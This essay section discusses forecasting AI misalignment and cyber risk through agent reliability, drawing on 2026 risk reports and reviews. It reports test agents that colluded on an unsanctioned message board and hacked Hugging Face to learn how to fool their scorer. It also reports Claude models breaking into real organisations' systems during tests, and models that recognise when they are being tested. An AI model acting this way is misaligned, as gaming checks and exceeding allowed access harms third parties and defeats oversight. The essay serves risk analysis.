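Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. Several of its eight main claims depend on reliability, though none mentions it by name. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. A covert operation can be a long task that a single visible mistake would ruin, so it requires much higher reliability than an operation that can fail and start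 again. The report also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which reflects the difference between a small L and a very large one in the break-even rule.

Turning the claim about covert capabilities into a forecast would require estimating how often a model could complete such an operation, how many times it could try, and how quickly both numbers are rising. Current tests make this difficult, since a test can no longer rule out a capability once models nearly always pass it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently because its best task-based tests had saturated.

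Reviewers have criticised Anthropic for concentrating on a single threshold. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's previous report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could automate all of it. Agents could have a large effect years before they are reliable enough to work without a person catching their mistakes.

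In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

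Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Forecasters therefore have good reason to give dates as ranges and to publish the success rate, task length and number of attempts behind them. Other people can then replace a bad assumption without rejecting the whole forecast.

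### Agents that did more than their task

A success rate measures how often an agent does what its operator wanted. In 2026, agents also caused harm by doing things nobody asked for.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It had accidentally given some agents impossible tasks, and many of those agents looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked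 so that they could fool it.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and because they tended to help other agents. Some ran experiments that gave the others information but were likely to ruin their own chance of passing. The investigators concluded that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A forecast based on how reliably one agent works would have underestimated the group, because it could lose many members and still succeed.

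Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four smaller incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude then broke into the systems of real organisations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

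The first three incidents came from six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. By that measure, the models stayed out of real systems in 99.996% of runs, but a company that carried out a million such runs could expect about 43 of them to end in a break-in.

The rate can be far higher in other tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test of Mythos 5 in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The two rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests and mostly different kinds of action. Internet access alone may not explain the gap, since Anthropic believed that Claude could have obtained it in the 141,006 runs too. A forecaster should therefore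 use a rate from conditions as close as possible to those in which the agent will work.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that OpenAI could have prevented the July break-in with known methods of controlling agents. They had expected companies to take basic precautions, and now think they were too confident about this. They also say they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. This corrects the idea that unreliability will delay harm, because caution about deploying an unreliable agent offers little protection if the agent can reach the internet during a test.

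Accidents can also slow development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold. A two-week pause would barely change the dates in the table, but a long hold on the largest run could change them more.

### Low risk because the models were limited

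Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

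The review was fairly light and based on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but the reviewers kept all their conclusions and Anthropic redacted nothing.

If limited capability keeps the risk low, that protection weakens with each better model, even if the models become no more inclined to do harm. Suppose a covert operation is so long that a model would complete it only 0.1% of the time. If horizons double every four months, its success rate would reach 10% in about 6 months under a constant hazard, 11 months under the Weibull, and 27 months under the log-logistic curve. Anthropic's August report covered six months, so under a constant hazard the success rate could rise a hundredfold between one report and the next.

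These figures are extrapolations far beyond what METR has measured, and a model that could complete a harmful operation might never attempt it. But they show why a low success rate on a very long task can be a poor guide to how much time remains.

Monitoring affects how many attempts a model can make. If developers would notice the first failed attempt and withdraw the model, a 0.1% success rate per attempt is a small risk. If the model could make a thousand attempts unnoticed, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. The reviewers' doubts about Anthropic's monitoring therefore matter more as the models improve.

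Good behaviour in tests may also become weaker evidence. In November, METR published a comparison of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, and they often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a trap. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may not behave the same way elsewhere.

To keep the risk low as capabilities grow, developers would have to show that their safeguards work against models that could do serious harm. A forecaster can't assume that they will have done this by the time the old protection disappears.

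### How fast will the limits lift?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, forecasts based on benchmarks would predict AI's effects on much ordinary work too early.

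Recent data from OpenAI suggest that the models themselves may be improving faster than before. In November its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text before the later training that turns it into an assistant or agent, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026, by about 0.156 a year.

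The acceleration may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of delayed research. If so, part of the fall came from applying that research all at once, and progress may slow once OpenAI has caught up. Ord has suggested the graph's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the measurement.

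Even a lasting acceleration wouldn't translate directly into reliability. By Mowshowitz's reading, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although agents improved enormously in that time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't measure this stage, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

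Progress has also sped up on other measures of capability, with one exception that matters for reliability. The research group Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML. Models in that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Threats that allow few attempts may therefore develop more slowly than threats that allow many.

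The two sides of this dispute mostly describe different steps of the forecast. Faster training raises an agent's success rate, while organisations determine how long people take to adopt it. A hospital that needs approval, new contracts and trained staff may not use an agent until years after it becomes reliable enough. A criminal group needs none of these, and an AI company can start using a new model internally before anyone outside has heard of it.

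Organisational delay is therefore a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals and similar institutions, but not to expect slow growth in cyberattacks or in accidents inside AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan have partly moved towards this view. They now say they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and they regard cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously.

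### Evidence that would change a forecast

| Evidence | Would bring harm forward | Would push it back |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' attempts and successes | Agents succeed more often, or attackers make far more attempts | Most campaigns end before they succeed |
| Tests against active defenders | Agents get in and stay hidden | Defenders stop them after early mistakes |
| Open-weight models | They catch up with closed models in hacking | The gap widens |
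| Success on thousands of short tasks | Failures become rare enough for one-chance operations | Agents still fail often on simple work |
| Unsanctioned actions when agents have internet access | They stay common while companies run more agents | They become rare, and isolation works |
| Operators' settings | Companies remove checks before agents are reliable | Companies keep checks that catch most failures |
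| Outside safety reviews | Reviewers still rely on limited capability as models improve | Reviewers find that safeguards would work without it |
| Pretraining loss | It keeps falling at the 2026 rate, and time horizons grow faster too | It returns to its earlier rate |

Better reliability can raise one risk forecast while lowering another. An agent that succeeds on 99% of short tasks is safer for a company that already uses agents without checks, but more useful to a spy who gets only one chance. How to interpret each row therefore depends on the threat being considered.

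Counts of attackers' attempts would help most with existing threats, but they are hard to get. If Google had reported that exploit_agent broke in 30 times in 3,000 attempts, the success rate would have been 1%, and a forecaster could have estimated how many more break-ins to expect if attempts became cheaper. If those 30 break-ins had taken only 100 attempts, the system would have been a serious threat even to organisations that attackers rarely target.
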